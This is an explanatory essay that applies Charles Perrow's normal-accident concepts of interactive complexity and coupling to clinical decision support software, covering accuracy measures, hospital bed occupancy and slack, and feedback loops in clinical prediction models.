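# Clinical decision support as complex but loosely coupled automation

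## What do "complex" and "loosely coupled" mean?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score, or a suggested diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient. Hospitals and clinics use it to warn of dangerous drug combinations, identify patients who may be getting worse, and mark suspicious areas on scans. The software makes mistakes, and much of its safety depends on how far a mistake can get before somebody stops it.

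In *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others. A reassuring view is that decision support software is complex but loosely coupled, because a clinician reviews its output, there is usually time to correct an error, and other tests and treatments are available. How much of this is true depends on what Perrow's terms mean and what counts as "the system".

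### Perrow's two axes

Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, four failures combined to cause it. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone, but together the failures put the plant into a state its designers had not foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted.

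Perrow calls an accident a system accident when several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. In a component accident, a part fails and the damage follows by a route that people can understand, even if they cannot block it. Component accidents are far more common, and Perrow thinks they are preventable. He counts Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as component accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. He calls system accidents "normal" because their possibility is built into the system, even if they rarely happen.

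Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned, unexpected or hidden ways. Perrow lists eight features that go with it, and four of them matter most for software in medicine. The first is the common-mode connection, where a single part serves several others, so that one fault disturbs them all. A laboratory feed that supplies both a risk score and the chart a doctor would use to check that score is an example. The second is the feedback loop, as when a high score prompts a blood test and the result changes the score. The third is indirect information. Operators at a nuclear plant have to infer the state of the core from instruments, much as a clinician infers an infection from temperature and blood counts. The fourth is limited understanding of the process. Perrow's other four features are parts packed close together, interconnected subsystems,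 controls that interact, and a shortage of substitutes. A linear system has the opposite features, such as single-purpose connections, separate subsystems, and processes that operators can observe directly.

Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. Perrow treats coupling as loose when the process can wait, people can do the steps in a different order, another method can reach the same goal, and there is slack, meaning spare time, staff, beds or supplies that let the system absorb a disturbance. Tightly coupled systems can have only the buffers and substitutes that designers built in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can also find ones nobody planned, such as a colleague in the next room who happens to know the patient. Loose coupling therefore gives some protection against the unforeseen failures that complexity produces.

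Perrow crosses the two properties to make a chart with four quadrants.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

When part of a dam gives way, engineers can see what has happened, but they cannot isolate the failure, and it brings down other parts. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A university is complex because it is full of unexpected interactions, some of which it even values. These seldom cause serious trouble because the university is loosely coupled: another teacher can stand in for an absent one, a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision, and students can reach the same knowledge through different courses. A nuclear plant also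 has unexpected interactions, but as with a dam, there is no time to wait when something fails. Defenders of decision support are in effect classing it with the university.

Perrow's discussion of management helps explain an advantage of that quadrant. He argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole. Complex systems need local control, because only the people closest to the work can make sense of small failures that interact. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of control at once and can hardly have both. A complex but loosely coupled system has time to spare, so it can leave these failures to the people closest to them, which in medicine means the clinician at the bedside.

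A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow points out that jet engines are more linear than the piston engines they replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

Perrow would abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign a complex and tightly coupled system only if it also had catastrophic potential, which he describes as killing hundreds of people at one blow or contaminating large amounts of land. He argues that trying harder cannot rule out a system accident in any complex and tightly coupled system, because the safeguards are themselves parts that can fail and interact. In his view, one may still accept that risk for the sake of what the system provides if the harm would be limited, but even a very small chance of destroying a city is too much. He also thinks risks to operators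 may be bearable, risks to users and bystanders less so, and risks to future generations least of all. He concedes that catastrophes are hard to produce even where the potential exists. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, but each lacked some other condition for disaster, such as the right wind or a nearby population. A wrong result from clinical software ordinarily endangers one patient, which is far below Perrow's threshold, though that assessment could change if the same error reached many patients.

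### The kinds of clinical decision support

Most decision support still consists of rule-based alerts. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a review of tools for choosing antibiotics, divides them into a majority that apply rules drawn from expert opinion and guidelines and a minority that use machine learning to find patterns in data. A typical rule fires when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, for a patient whose potassium is low. Such rules are easy to inspect, but *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* lists their practical weaknesses as a lack of specificity, poor timing and an incomplete picture of the clinical context.

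A risk score is a number, usually a probability, that a model calculates from the patient's record. It may estimate the chance of a heart attack over some years, or the chance that a patient on the ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An image reader analyses a scan, a photograph or a tissue slide and marks or names what it finds. A language-model adviser, a newer kind of tool, uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to summarise a patient's history and propose possible diagnoses. The clinician can ask it questions. *A roadmap for medical large language models* stresses that such models can work with free text, which the older rule-based systems could not, and warns that a plausible suggestion given without proper context may influence a clinician's judgement.

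In all of these systems, the software's output reaches the patient through a clinician. An autonomous diagnostic system, by contrast, issues its result without a clinician interpreting the underlying image or data. One example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

The degree of coupling can vary within one kind of decision support. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, says it does not intend to enforce its device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If a program with the same function predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency keeps it under oversight. The agency generally considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have enough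 time to review the basis of a recommendation independently. In Perrow's terms this is a judgement about coupling, because the two programs may use nearly the same inputs and calculation but leave very different amounts of time for catching an error.

### How to read accuracy figures

Claims about these tools usually come with a few standard measures. To illustrate them, suppose a hospital runs an alert on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

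| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value, which nurses and doctors experience directly, is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven alerts in ten are false, even though the tool is right about nine in ten patients without the disease, because those patients outnumber patients with the disease by 19 to 1.

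Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common the disease is among the patients, as well as on the model. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to between 7 and 8%. A hospital that buys a tool based on figures from a sicker population may find that more of its alerts are false than it expected.

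Most models produce a graded score, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which an alert appears. Lowering the threshold detects more sick patients but also triggers more false alerts. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table's 50 sick and 950 well patients form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, which give a rough estimate of the AUC. In 40 × 855 = 34,200 of these pairs, only the sick patient has an alert, which is the correct order. In another 12,350, the patients tie because both have an alert or neither does. Counting each tie as half gives 40,375 out of 47,500, or 0.85. The tool therefore has a respectable AUC even though most of its alerts are false.

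These measures describe how well the model sorts patients. They don't cover whether anyone read the alert, how long that person had to act, or what else might have caught the ten patients the tool missed, for whom it produced no alert to review.

### Four things one might call the system

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies the engineering discipline of systems safety to AI, is about this gap. Accidents come from a combination of factors across a whole system, but the paper argues that work on AI routinely confuses making a system safe with making one part of it work better. This confusion is easy to make with clinical software because "the system" can mean at least four things.

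The smallest system is the model, which turns a patient's data into an output. It can be complex, but we can say little about its coupling to patient care until we know where the output goes. The next level is the model together with its user. This level includes clinician review, the check of a result before anyone acts on it. The hospital is larger still, and most of any slack is there, because it contains the laboratory that could run a second test, the bed a patient could move to and the staff who may or may not be free. The largest system is all the hospitals that run the same model. Even if they have no dealings with one another, they can share an exposure to common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several parts or sites at once.

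Common-mode failure can also undo safeguards inside a single clinic. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives an example from radiation therapy. A clinic has a second physicist check every treatment plan, but on an overly busy day both physicists are short of time and miss the same item. The second check adds less protection when the same cause can make both checks fail.

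A claim of loose coupling may be true at one of these levels and false at another. Perrow writes that a system can be tightly coupled internally but loosely coupled to other systems. His work alone doesn't support the reassuring claim that clinical decision support is loosely coupled, because his examples of complex and tightly coupled systems include hospitals and medical equipment.

### What is wrong with the chart, and what it is good for

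Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, not measurement. In a footnote that Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) quote in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, he grants that he may have inferred the coupling and complexity of some systems from a rough idea of their accident rates. If so, the theory is partly circular. Air traffic control would count as loosely coupled because it has few accidents, and its loose coupling would then explain why it has few accidents. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also finds the concepts ill-defined, and adds that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents.

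Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors raise several further objections. Perrow gives a whole industry one position on his chart, although designs within an industry vary. He puts space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. He also compares likelihoods without saying which events he means. A refinery is more dangerous than a teddy-bear factory mainly because of what it could release, and examining linear interactions would not show this. The group also argues that the accident record does not fit the chart, since nuclear weapons and airliners have had remarkably few accidents while mining, which sits low on the chart, has had many.

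This last objection is weaker than it looks because Perrow's theory is about system accidents. He says that the usual accident in mining and manufacturing is a preventable component failure, so a high overall accident rate in mines does not refute him. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as a dangerous form of manufacturing that he ranked too low, but his chart lists them separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. However, counting only system accidents makes the theory harder to test if analysts have to decide after the event which accidents were of that kind.

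Measuring complexity and coupling would help, and a few people have tried. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes a study in which Wolf modelled petroleum refineries as networks of process units and pipes and estimated the maximum number of states each plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions, as Perrow would expect. In Sammarco's own experiment, 32 people operated a simpler and a more complex simulation of a lighting control system, and found the more complex one less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. These results give some support for treating complexity as a measurable property. But Wolf's index applies only to refineries, and a lighting simulation is very different from a ward where much of the complexity lies in what people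 do.

Another problem with treating the axes as separate scales is that, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity on Perrow's definitions. When every part is tightly linked to many others, a change in one soon reaches the rest, and more unplanned interactions become possible. Perrow also lists a shortage of substitutes as a mark of both complexity and tight coupling. "Complex but loosely coupled" may therefore not be a stable description of clinical software. If a hospital connects a risk score directly to its orders and staffing so that it can act on the score faster, it tightens the coupling and probably adds to the complexity.

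None of the critics rejects the concepts of complexity and coupling. Leveson and colleagues call Perrow's identification of them a substantial and important contribution, and Dulac and colleagues advise designers to reduce both and accept some loss of efficiency in return. Their example is air traffic control, which they argue is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors that do not interact and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected in time. Wong and Pawlicki note that nobody has built a technique for analysing incidents based on Perrow's theory, though it has shaped how people think about safety, including in radiation oncology.

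The chart is therefore most useful for raising questions about a particular design and a particular harm. "Medical AI", like "manufacturing", is too broad a category to usefully classify as loosely coupled or not. For a sepsis alarm, useful questions include how many minutes a nurse has between the alarm and the point when treatment would be too late, who else would notice if the alarm failed to sound, and whether that person relies on the same data as the alarm.

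## Are hospitals loosely coupled?

How tightly clinical software is coupled depends largely on the hospital where it runs, because most of the slack that could absorb a software error is in the hospital. Scholars who have applied Perrow's theory to medicine disagree about whether hospitals are loosely coupled.

### Where scholars put the hospital

Perrow's position is unclear. His 1984 chart does not include hospitals. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, opens with a list of complex and tightly coupled systems that includes hospitals, but goes on to mention hospital procedures among the risky systems that people are only now beginning to recognise. Neither passage discusses how a hospital works.

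*To Err is Human* (2000), an influential Institute of Medicine report on medical error in the US, notes that Perrow did not classify health care. It agrees with writers who consider health care complex and tightly coupled, giving the emergency room, surgical suite and intensive care unit as examples. In a note, it adds that care may be loosely coupled elsewhere, as when a patient moves from an ambulance to an emergency room, then to an outpatient clinic and to care at home. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says in its summary of Perrow's book that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

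Harrison and Tamuz (2005) take nearly the opposite view. They drew on interviews about medication errors with 342 professionals and administrators in three teaching hospitals, and concluded that hospitals are complex but their clinical processes have traditionally been loosely coupled. Loose coupling makes care inefficient, but it gives staff chances to catch an error before it does harm, and harm to one patient does not usually spread to others. In a fuller article, Tamuz and Harrison (2006) keep loose coupling as the general rule but make exceptions for emergency, technology-based, chemical and automated procedures.

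Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, also hold that hospital operations are usually loosely coupled, because each unit has its own staff and some freedom to run itself. Richard Cook was also the first author of the 1998 report that the Institute cites for the view that health care is tightly coupled. The two positions may be compatible, because the Institute's examples are rooms where a patient's condition can change from minute to minute, whereas Cook and Rasmussen describe how one department affects another. An operating theatre, for example, can be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the wards.

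### Procedures that leave no time

Tamuz and Harrison's four exceptions differ in how they fail Perrow's tests for loose coupling, as a typical example of each shows.

| Procedure | Can it wait? | Can the steps change order? | Is there another method? | Is there slack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency:** restarting a heart | No | Hardly | Sometimes | Only the staff who are free at that minute |
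| **Technology-based:** drug pumps during heart surgery | Not once surgery has begun | Hardly | A manual backup, if the team has prepared one | Only what the team set out beforehand |
| **Chemical:** a chemotherapy infusion | Often before the dose, not after it | No | Before the dose, yes; afterwards perhaps an antidote | Time for checks, until the drug is in the patient |
| **Automated:** an electronic order that goes straight to the pharmacy | Yes, but only if someone has built in a pause | Only as the software permits | Paper or telephone | Fewer people handle the order |

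An emergency is tightly coupled because of the patient's condition, and no design can remove that coupling. A chemical procedure may be loosely coupled for days while staff plan the dose, then become tightly coupled once the drug enters a vein. In the automated case, the patient may not need urgent treatment. The speed and the fixed sequence come from the software, so designers could change them.

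A case in the Institute's report illustrates the technology-based kind. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three drug pumps for a heart procedure, one of them a slightly different model from those she had used before. The anaesthetist usually checked the pumps while the nurse was finishing, but he was running late from a previous operation and only glanced at them. Halfway through surgery, the patient's blood pressure rose. The anaesthetist started another pump, saw that nothing was flowing, and opened a clamp on its tubing. An alarm on a second device then distracted him, and when he returned to the pump, the drug had been flowing freely into the patient. The patient recovered. The hospital never established whether the tubing, the settings or the pump was at fault.

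The Institute calls this system complex because three devices were running side by side and two had problems at once, and tightly coupled because of the many dependent steps from assembly to alarm. The anaesthetist's lateness also matters. On most days the team had time for its routine check, but a delay in a different operation used up that time, so the slack at the operating table depended on the morning's schedule.

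Coupling can vary widely within a single specialty, such as cancer treatment. In *Improving Patient Safety in Clinical Oncology*, Chera, Mazur and colleagues (2015) argue that many oncology processes are complex and tightly coupled, partly because the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is often narrow. They place individual procedures on a version of Perrow's chart, with separate entries for a single chemotherapy infusion and a whole course of outpatient chemotherapy. Separate entries make sense because a course leaves days between doses in which somebody may notice a mistake. In an acute leukaemia crisis, however, an error can reach the patient very quickly. Coupling is looser where several clinicians look at the same scans or discuss a case together.

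Hospice care moves slowly, yet Chera and colleagues point out that errors can still reach the patient if no later step includes a routine check. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for errors. This is a problem for the reassuring view of decision support, which tends to treat the hours before harm as protection in themselves.

The same group tried to loosen the coupling in its own radiotherapy department at the University of North Carolina. Staff there may refuse to continue planning if the record does not state whether the patient is pregnant, has a pacemaker or has had radiation before. Twenty to thirty people attend a daily meeting to review patients' plans before treatment. Between 2012 and 2014, staff reported 880 errors and near-errors, which led to 63 formal improvement projects. The department believes that fewer patients now need a new plan partway through treatment.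 However, it introduced its changes at different times and had no comparison group, so its figures cannot show how much the added checks contributed. The changes themselves are evidence that a department can decide, to some extent, how tightly coupled it will be.

### What computerised order entry takes away

With computerised order entry, a doctor types a prescription or test request into a system that sends it directly to the department concerned. A paper drug order might go from the doctor to a clerk, then a pharmacist, then a nurse. Each handover can introduce a mistake, such as a misread dose, but it also gives someone a chance to question the order. Order entry prevents many of the copying errors, but some of the people who would have read the order no longer see it.

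Harrison and Tamuz argue that linking ordering and dispensing more tightly improves efficiency and routine safety but may make errors more likely to spread across patients and units. A wrong default dose in the ordering software can affect every patient whose doctor accepts it, while a dose misjudged on paper harms one patient.

Invented figures show why this trade is hard to evaluate. Suppose 500 wrong orders a year reach patients in a hospital that uses paper. With order entry the number falls to 200, but once in ten years a faulty dose table adds 2,000 before anyone notices. The average is then 400 a year, still better than paper. In nine years out of ten, though, the hospital has only 200, and its staff have good reason to think that errors have fallen by 60%. A study lasting a year or two would probably miss the bad year. If the faulty table affected 4,000 orders instead of 2,000, the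 average would be 600, worse than with paper, but the ordinary years would look the same.

Harrison and Tamuz say that errors may spread, but they could not establish from their interviews how often this happens. They also warn against the obvious remedy of adding more checks, which can make a process harder to understand. Pharmacy managers told them that redundancy could also lead to complacency.

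Cook and Rasmussen argue more broadly that information technology is "a potent form of coupling". It can also limit how staff respond to local conditions, they write, as when some systems require nurses to scan a bar code before giving a drug. Jabin (2026), in *Why digital health fails silently*, argues from incident reports that shared digital systems allow a local fault, such as a wrong setting or a mismatched patient identity, to affect many patients or services. According to Jabin, such faults often stay hidden until much later in care, and the clinician who then sees the consequences may not be able to tell where they began. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how common these incidents are.

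Chera and colleagues see automation more favourably, and rank it as the most effective way to reduce interactive complexity. Their department changed its software to name each radiation beam and plan automatically, because staff comparing several alternatives had sometimes carried the wrong one forward. This doesn't contradict Cook and Rasmussen, because software can make a process more predictable and also speed an error through it. Software can also slow a process down, for example by holding an order with an unusual dose until a second person confirms it. It is therefore fair to say that information technology tightens coupling when a hospital uses it to remove handovers, but this isn't true of every design.

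### How a full hospital "goes solid"

Even a procedure that can normally wait may lose its slack when the hospital fills up. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", a slang term from nuclear power. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, because the steam compresses and absorbs changes in pressure. When water fills it completely, it suddenly becomes hard to control. Spare beds give a hospital the same kind of slack that steam gives a boiler. If intensive care is full, staff can keep a new patient in the emergency or recovery room for a while. If those are full too, a small event in one unit starts to determine what all the others can do.

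Their main example comes from a large American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation on patient A, a nurse phoned the recovery room and learned that it was full. Patient B was there because intensive care, where B should have gone straight from surgery, had no free bed. Patient C was well enough to move from intensive care to an ordinary ward, but patient D was still in the bed C needed. D was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him, and this delay held up the operating theatre.

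The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched the expected end of each operation to an expected discharge. Senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds and when individual operations could start, and the hospital created a new post to centralise control of beds. Perrow expects this kind of central control under tight coupling, and it had the drawback he describes, which is that the managers who could see the whole hospital did not know the patients.

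Staff in a full hospital also have reasons to conceal what little slack remains. Cook and Rasmussen describe units that claim an empty bed is still "being cleaned", and clinicians who keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone due for surgery. Each move protects one unit but prolongs the shortage for the others. In another case, a team had already anaesthetised a patient when it learned that the intensive care bed it was counting on would not be free, because the patient in it had got worse. The team cancelled the operation. By then, staff there routinely began surgery expecting that a bed would become free.

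Cook and Rasmussen argue that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to recover from, though it does not directly cause them. They explain this with Rasmussen's earlier model, in which an organisation moves within a space bounded by financial failure, unmanageable workload and accidents. Pressure to save money and effort pushes it away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. A loosely coupled hospital moves in small steps and can stay fairly near the accident boundary without crossing it. Once it goes solid, it moves in large steps, so an event that would ordinarily be trivial may carry it across.

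The same paper also describes a less direct way that information systems tighten coupling. They help managers remove inefficiency, which lets hospitals run closer to full but removes the spare capacity that served as a buffer.

This argument rests on cases and a model. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that there is little research on the question and call for measures that could detect when a hospital has gone solid. It is uncertain whether the change is as sudden as it is in a boiler. In *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain*, Kohn, Halpern and Kerlin (2016) contrast two pictures of an intensive care unit, as a balloon that stretches until it bursts and as a motor whose efficiency changes continuously with the load. The boiler is closer to the balloon. If the motor is the better comparison, a hospital loses its looseness gradually, and staff could not identify a point at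 which it has gone.

### How often slack is missing

The best available evidence on slack is bed occupancy, the share of staffed beds with a patient in them. In *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage*, Leuchter, Delarmente and colleagues (2025) found that average occupancy in the United States rose from 63.9% between 2009 and 2019 to 75.3% in the year from May 2023. The average daily number of patients hardly changed, but hospitals had 16% fewer staffed beds. The buffer of empty staffed beds shrank by over 40%, from about 290,000 to 167,000. If admission rates and bed numbers stay as they are, the ageing population would raise adult bed occupancy to about 85% by 2032, a level that some experts regard as a national shortage.

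England is already well past that level in winter. NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2025) put adult general and acute bed occupancy at 95.4% in the first week of December, and the *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) put it at 95.7% in the first week of January. In early March NHS Providers still reported 95.2%, and almost 14,000 beds a day held patients who, like patient D, no longer needed to be in hospital. Commenting on a week when occupancy averaged 94.2%, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine said in *Emergency Departments face ‘bleak scenes’ as winter crisis continues* (2026) that wards at such levels "essentially have no beds left".

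No single occupancy rate marks the point at which a hospital runs out of slack. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*, a 2026 study of how hospitals place patients when the right ward is full, describes 85% as a common target and reports a disputed finding that deaths begin to rise above 92.5%. It also notes that occupancy does not measure how ill the patients are or how much nursing they need. The slack at a given occupancy also depends on the number of beds. If patients arrive independently of one another, the number present typically varies by about the square root of its average. A 10-bed unit with an average of 7.5 patients has room for 2.5 more, which is less than one typical fluctuation (√7.5 ≈ 2.7). A 100-bed hospital with an average of 75 has room for 25 more, or nearly three typical fluctuations (√75 ≈ 8.7). Both average 75% occupancy,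 but the small unit will run out of beds far more often.

Records from English neonatal intensive care fit this reasoning. According to *Capacity Planning for Small Hospitals and Departments*, around 40% of units were never full at the 6 a.m. count, and units with fewer than 20 beds tended to be full on more days than larger ones. Occupancy in the United States also varies widely around the national average. Leuchter and colleagues found that it was 43% in Wyoming and 88% in Rhode Island.

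Slack also changes over the day and the week. *Impact of emergency department overcrowding on the occurrence of in-hospital cardiac arrest* used almost 110,000 counts of the patients in one emergency department, taken every ten minutes. The department was emptiest at dawn and fullest in the afternoon. The number of its patients waiting for a bed elsewhere in the hospital grew through Monday and Tuesday, stayed high until Friday afternoon and was low at the weekend. On average the department had about 131 patients for every 100 beds, so even its quieter hours did not necessarily have slack.

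Doctors call this waiting "boarding", and it is close to a direct observation of the blockage that Cook and Rasmussen describe. The U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Wait times for emergency hospitalization keep getting higher* reports an analysis of 46 million emergency visits that ended in admission at 1,500 American hospitals between 2017 and 2024. From 2022 to 2024, more than a quarter of these patients waited at least four hours for a bed in ordinary months, and about 35% did in winter. By 2024, waits were worse even in the best months than they had been in the worst months of 2017 to 2019. National hospital standards set the limit at four hours, so for a large minority of emergency admissions, the buffer that Cook and Rasmussen assumed was already in use.

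Building more beds may not restore the buffer for long. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system ends up operating at its capacity. *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows* reports a similar pattern from hospital managers, who said that whenever they added beds and staff, patients soon filled the new beds and occupancy returned to its earlier level.

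How a hospital organises its work also makes a difference. The U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Waiting for a bed, but not for care* describes a 2026 study of 56 hospitals, some of which send ward doctors to the emergency department to take over patients still waiting for a bed. In the study, 23% of waiting patients spent at least four hours without a ward team. Some hospitals consistently completed the handover in less than four hours, while others took more than a day. Alex Janke, one of the lead researchers, attributes this difference to how a hospital arranges the work as well as how full it is. Sending the doctor to the patient is the kind of substitution Perrow associates with loose coupling, and a hospital can do it even when it has no free beds.

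### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears when claims are about a specific procedure at a specific time. The Institute of Medicine is right about an operation in progress, and Harrison and Tamuz are right about a routine prescription that a pharmacist and a nurse will both read before the patient takes it. Cook and Rasmussen explain how a discharge that could safely wait until evening one week can hold up surgery the next. The federal agency's description of hospitals as tightly coupled is too broad because it covers all three cases.

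It is harder to say whether hospitals are normally loosely or tightly coupled. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen wrote that hospitals were usually loosely coupled, and treated going solid as a departure from that state. This view is hard to defend for English hospitals that are 95% full from December to March, and increasingly so for American ones. But occupancy bears on only one of Perrow's tests. A doctor in a full hospital can often still repeat a blood test, ask a colleague, or watch a stable patient for another hour. Wong and Pawlicki note that there are different types of coupling, and that engineers use these distinctions to design safer systems. The crowding studies measure only the availability of beds and teams.

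The scholars also disagree about what loose coupling means, which data on hospitals can't settle. Perrow's tests concern what a process allows, while Chera and colleagues ask whether people can effectively detect a failure and respond to it. Slow hospice care with no later checks looks loosely coupled by Perrow's tests but much less so by theirs. Their definition suits decision support better, because a mistaken low-risk score can stay in a patient's record for days without giving anyone a reason to look again.

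A hospital choosing software will therefore learn little from a trial in a quiet month about how the software will work in a busy month such as January. The model's calculations may be the same in both, but in January a nurse who doubts its advice may find that the doctor is busy, the scanner has a queue and the intensive care unit has no free bed.

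## What makes a clinical prediction tool complex?

A tool's complexity can come from the tool itself or from its surroundings, while the slack around it comes mostly from the hospital. People who call clinical software complex may mean that it has many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that it is opaque, so users cannot follow how it reaches a result, or that it is interactively complex. Perrow's theory concerns only interactive complexity, which a tool can have without being large or opaque.

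### Size, opacity and interaction

Writers on AI often conflate these meanings. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) define complexity much as Perrow does, but their evidence that AI systems are complex is that GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters and inner workings that are difficult to understand. They also observe that older translation programs worked in stages, each with its own checks, whereas a single neural network now does the whole job without them. The lack of intermediate checks makes an error harder to locate, but it does not show that the network will disturb anything around it.

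A clinic might decide on referrals using a neural network that takes one photograph of a retina and returns one result. The network may have millions of parameters, and nobody may be able to explain a particular result, but the process is still nearly linear because the photograph, the result and the referral follow one another in a visible sequence. A regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the products, can be part of a much more complex process. If it draws on laboratory, pharmacy and nursing records, and its score influences which tests and drugs a patient gets, the score soon affects the regression's own inputs.

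| Tool | Parameters | Can a user follow the calculation? | Interactions once installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-rule drug alert** | Few or none | Yes | Few, but it depends on drug codes kept elsewhere |
| **Regression on ward records** | Tens | Yes | Many |
| **Network reading one photograph** | Millions | No | Few |
| **Language model reading the whole record** | Billions | No | Many |

Machine-learning models have not consistently outperformed well-specified statistical ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, so a hospital that chooses a regression for its simplicity may not lose any accuracy. The regression will be smaller and less opaque than a machine-learning model, but the interactions will remain.

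### A model that reads the clinician's suspicion

Much of a patient's record describes what clinicians did. A white blood cell count is a measurement of the patient, but the decision to order one in the middle of the night shows that somebody was worried. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that patients with a normal count taken at an unusual time had, on average, worse three-year survival than patients with an abnormal count.

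To test how much a model can predict from such traces, the group used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records list what staff ordered and did on the first day, but contain no test results. A neural network using these records, along with demographic and admission details, predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89. The best published model using the full record, including results and notes, had reached 0.95. The gap was similar for readmission within 30 days (0.71 against 0.77) and slightly smaller for long stays (0.82 against 0.86).

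The comparison shows that a model could perform nearly as well without any measurements of the patient's body. It doesn't prove that models with the full record rely on clinicians' actions. The comparison is also imperfect, because the published model was tuned to two hospitals and the billing data for a patient admitted late in the evening might cover only half an hour.

A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can create a loop. A doctor suspects a heart attack and orders troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The model has learned that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, so its score rises. The doctor sees the high score and feels more confident, although there is no new information about the patient. In Perrow's terms, this is a common-mode connection because the same suspicion affects both the doctor's judgement and the score that seems to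 confirm it. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial sepsis alarm, had a similar connection because its inputs included antibiotic orders.

The troponin result may then come back normal. The doctor can rule out a heart attack, but the score may stay high because the test was ordered. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that a doctor puzzled by the score may do further investigations outside normal practice. The model's training data then become a poorer guide to the patients it is scoring.

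They also see a use for models based on a doctor's actions. If such a model rates a patient as low risk but a model based on the patient's scan rates the risk as high, either the doctor or the scan model has probably missed something.

### A model that changes its own training data

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops from self-defeating ones. For example, a high predicted chance of death can lead a clinical team to decisions that make death more likely, whereas a warning of readmission can prompt a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission.

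Most warnings are meant to prevent the outcome they predict, but preventing it lowers the risk that the model learns when the hospital retrains it. Suppose that 100 patients arrive with the same pattern of results, and 40 of them would die without a warning. The model flags them all, staff save 10, and the hospital records 30 deaths. A model retrained on these records will give the pattern a risk of 30%. If staff respond less urgently to 30% than to 40%, some future patients who could have been saved will die. This can happen without any part failing, since the warning was right, the staff acted on it, the records are accurate, and retraining is a standard way to keep a model up to date.

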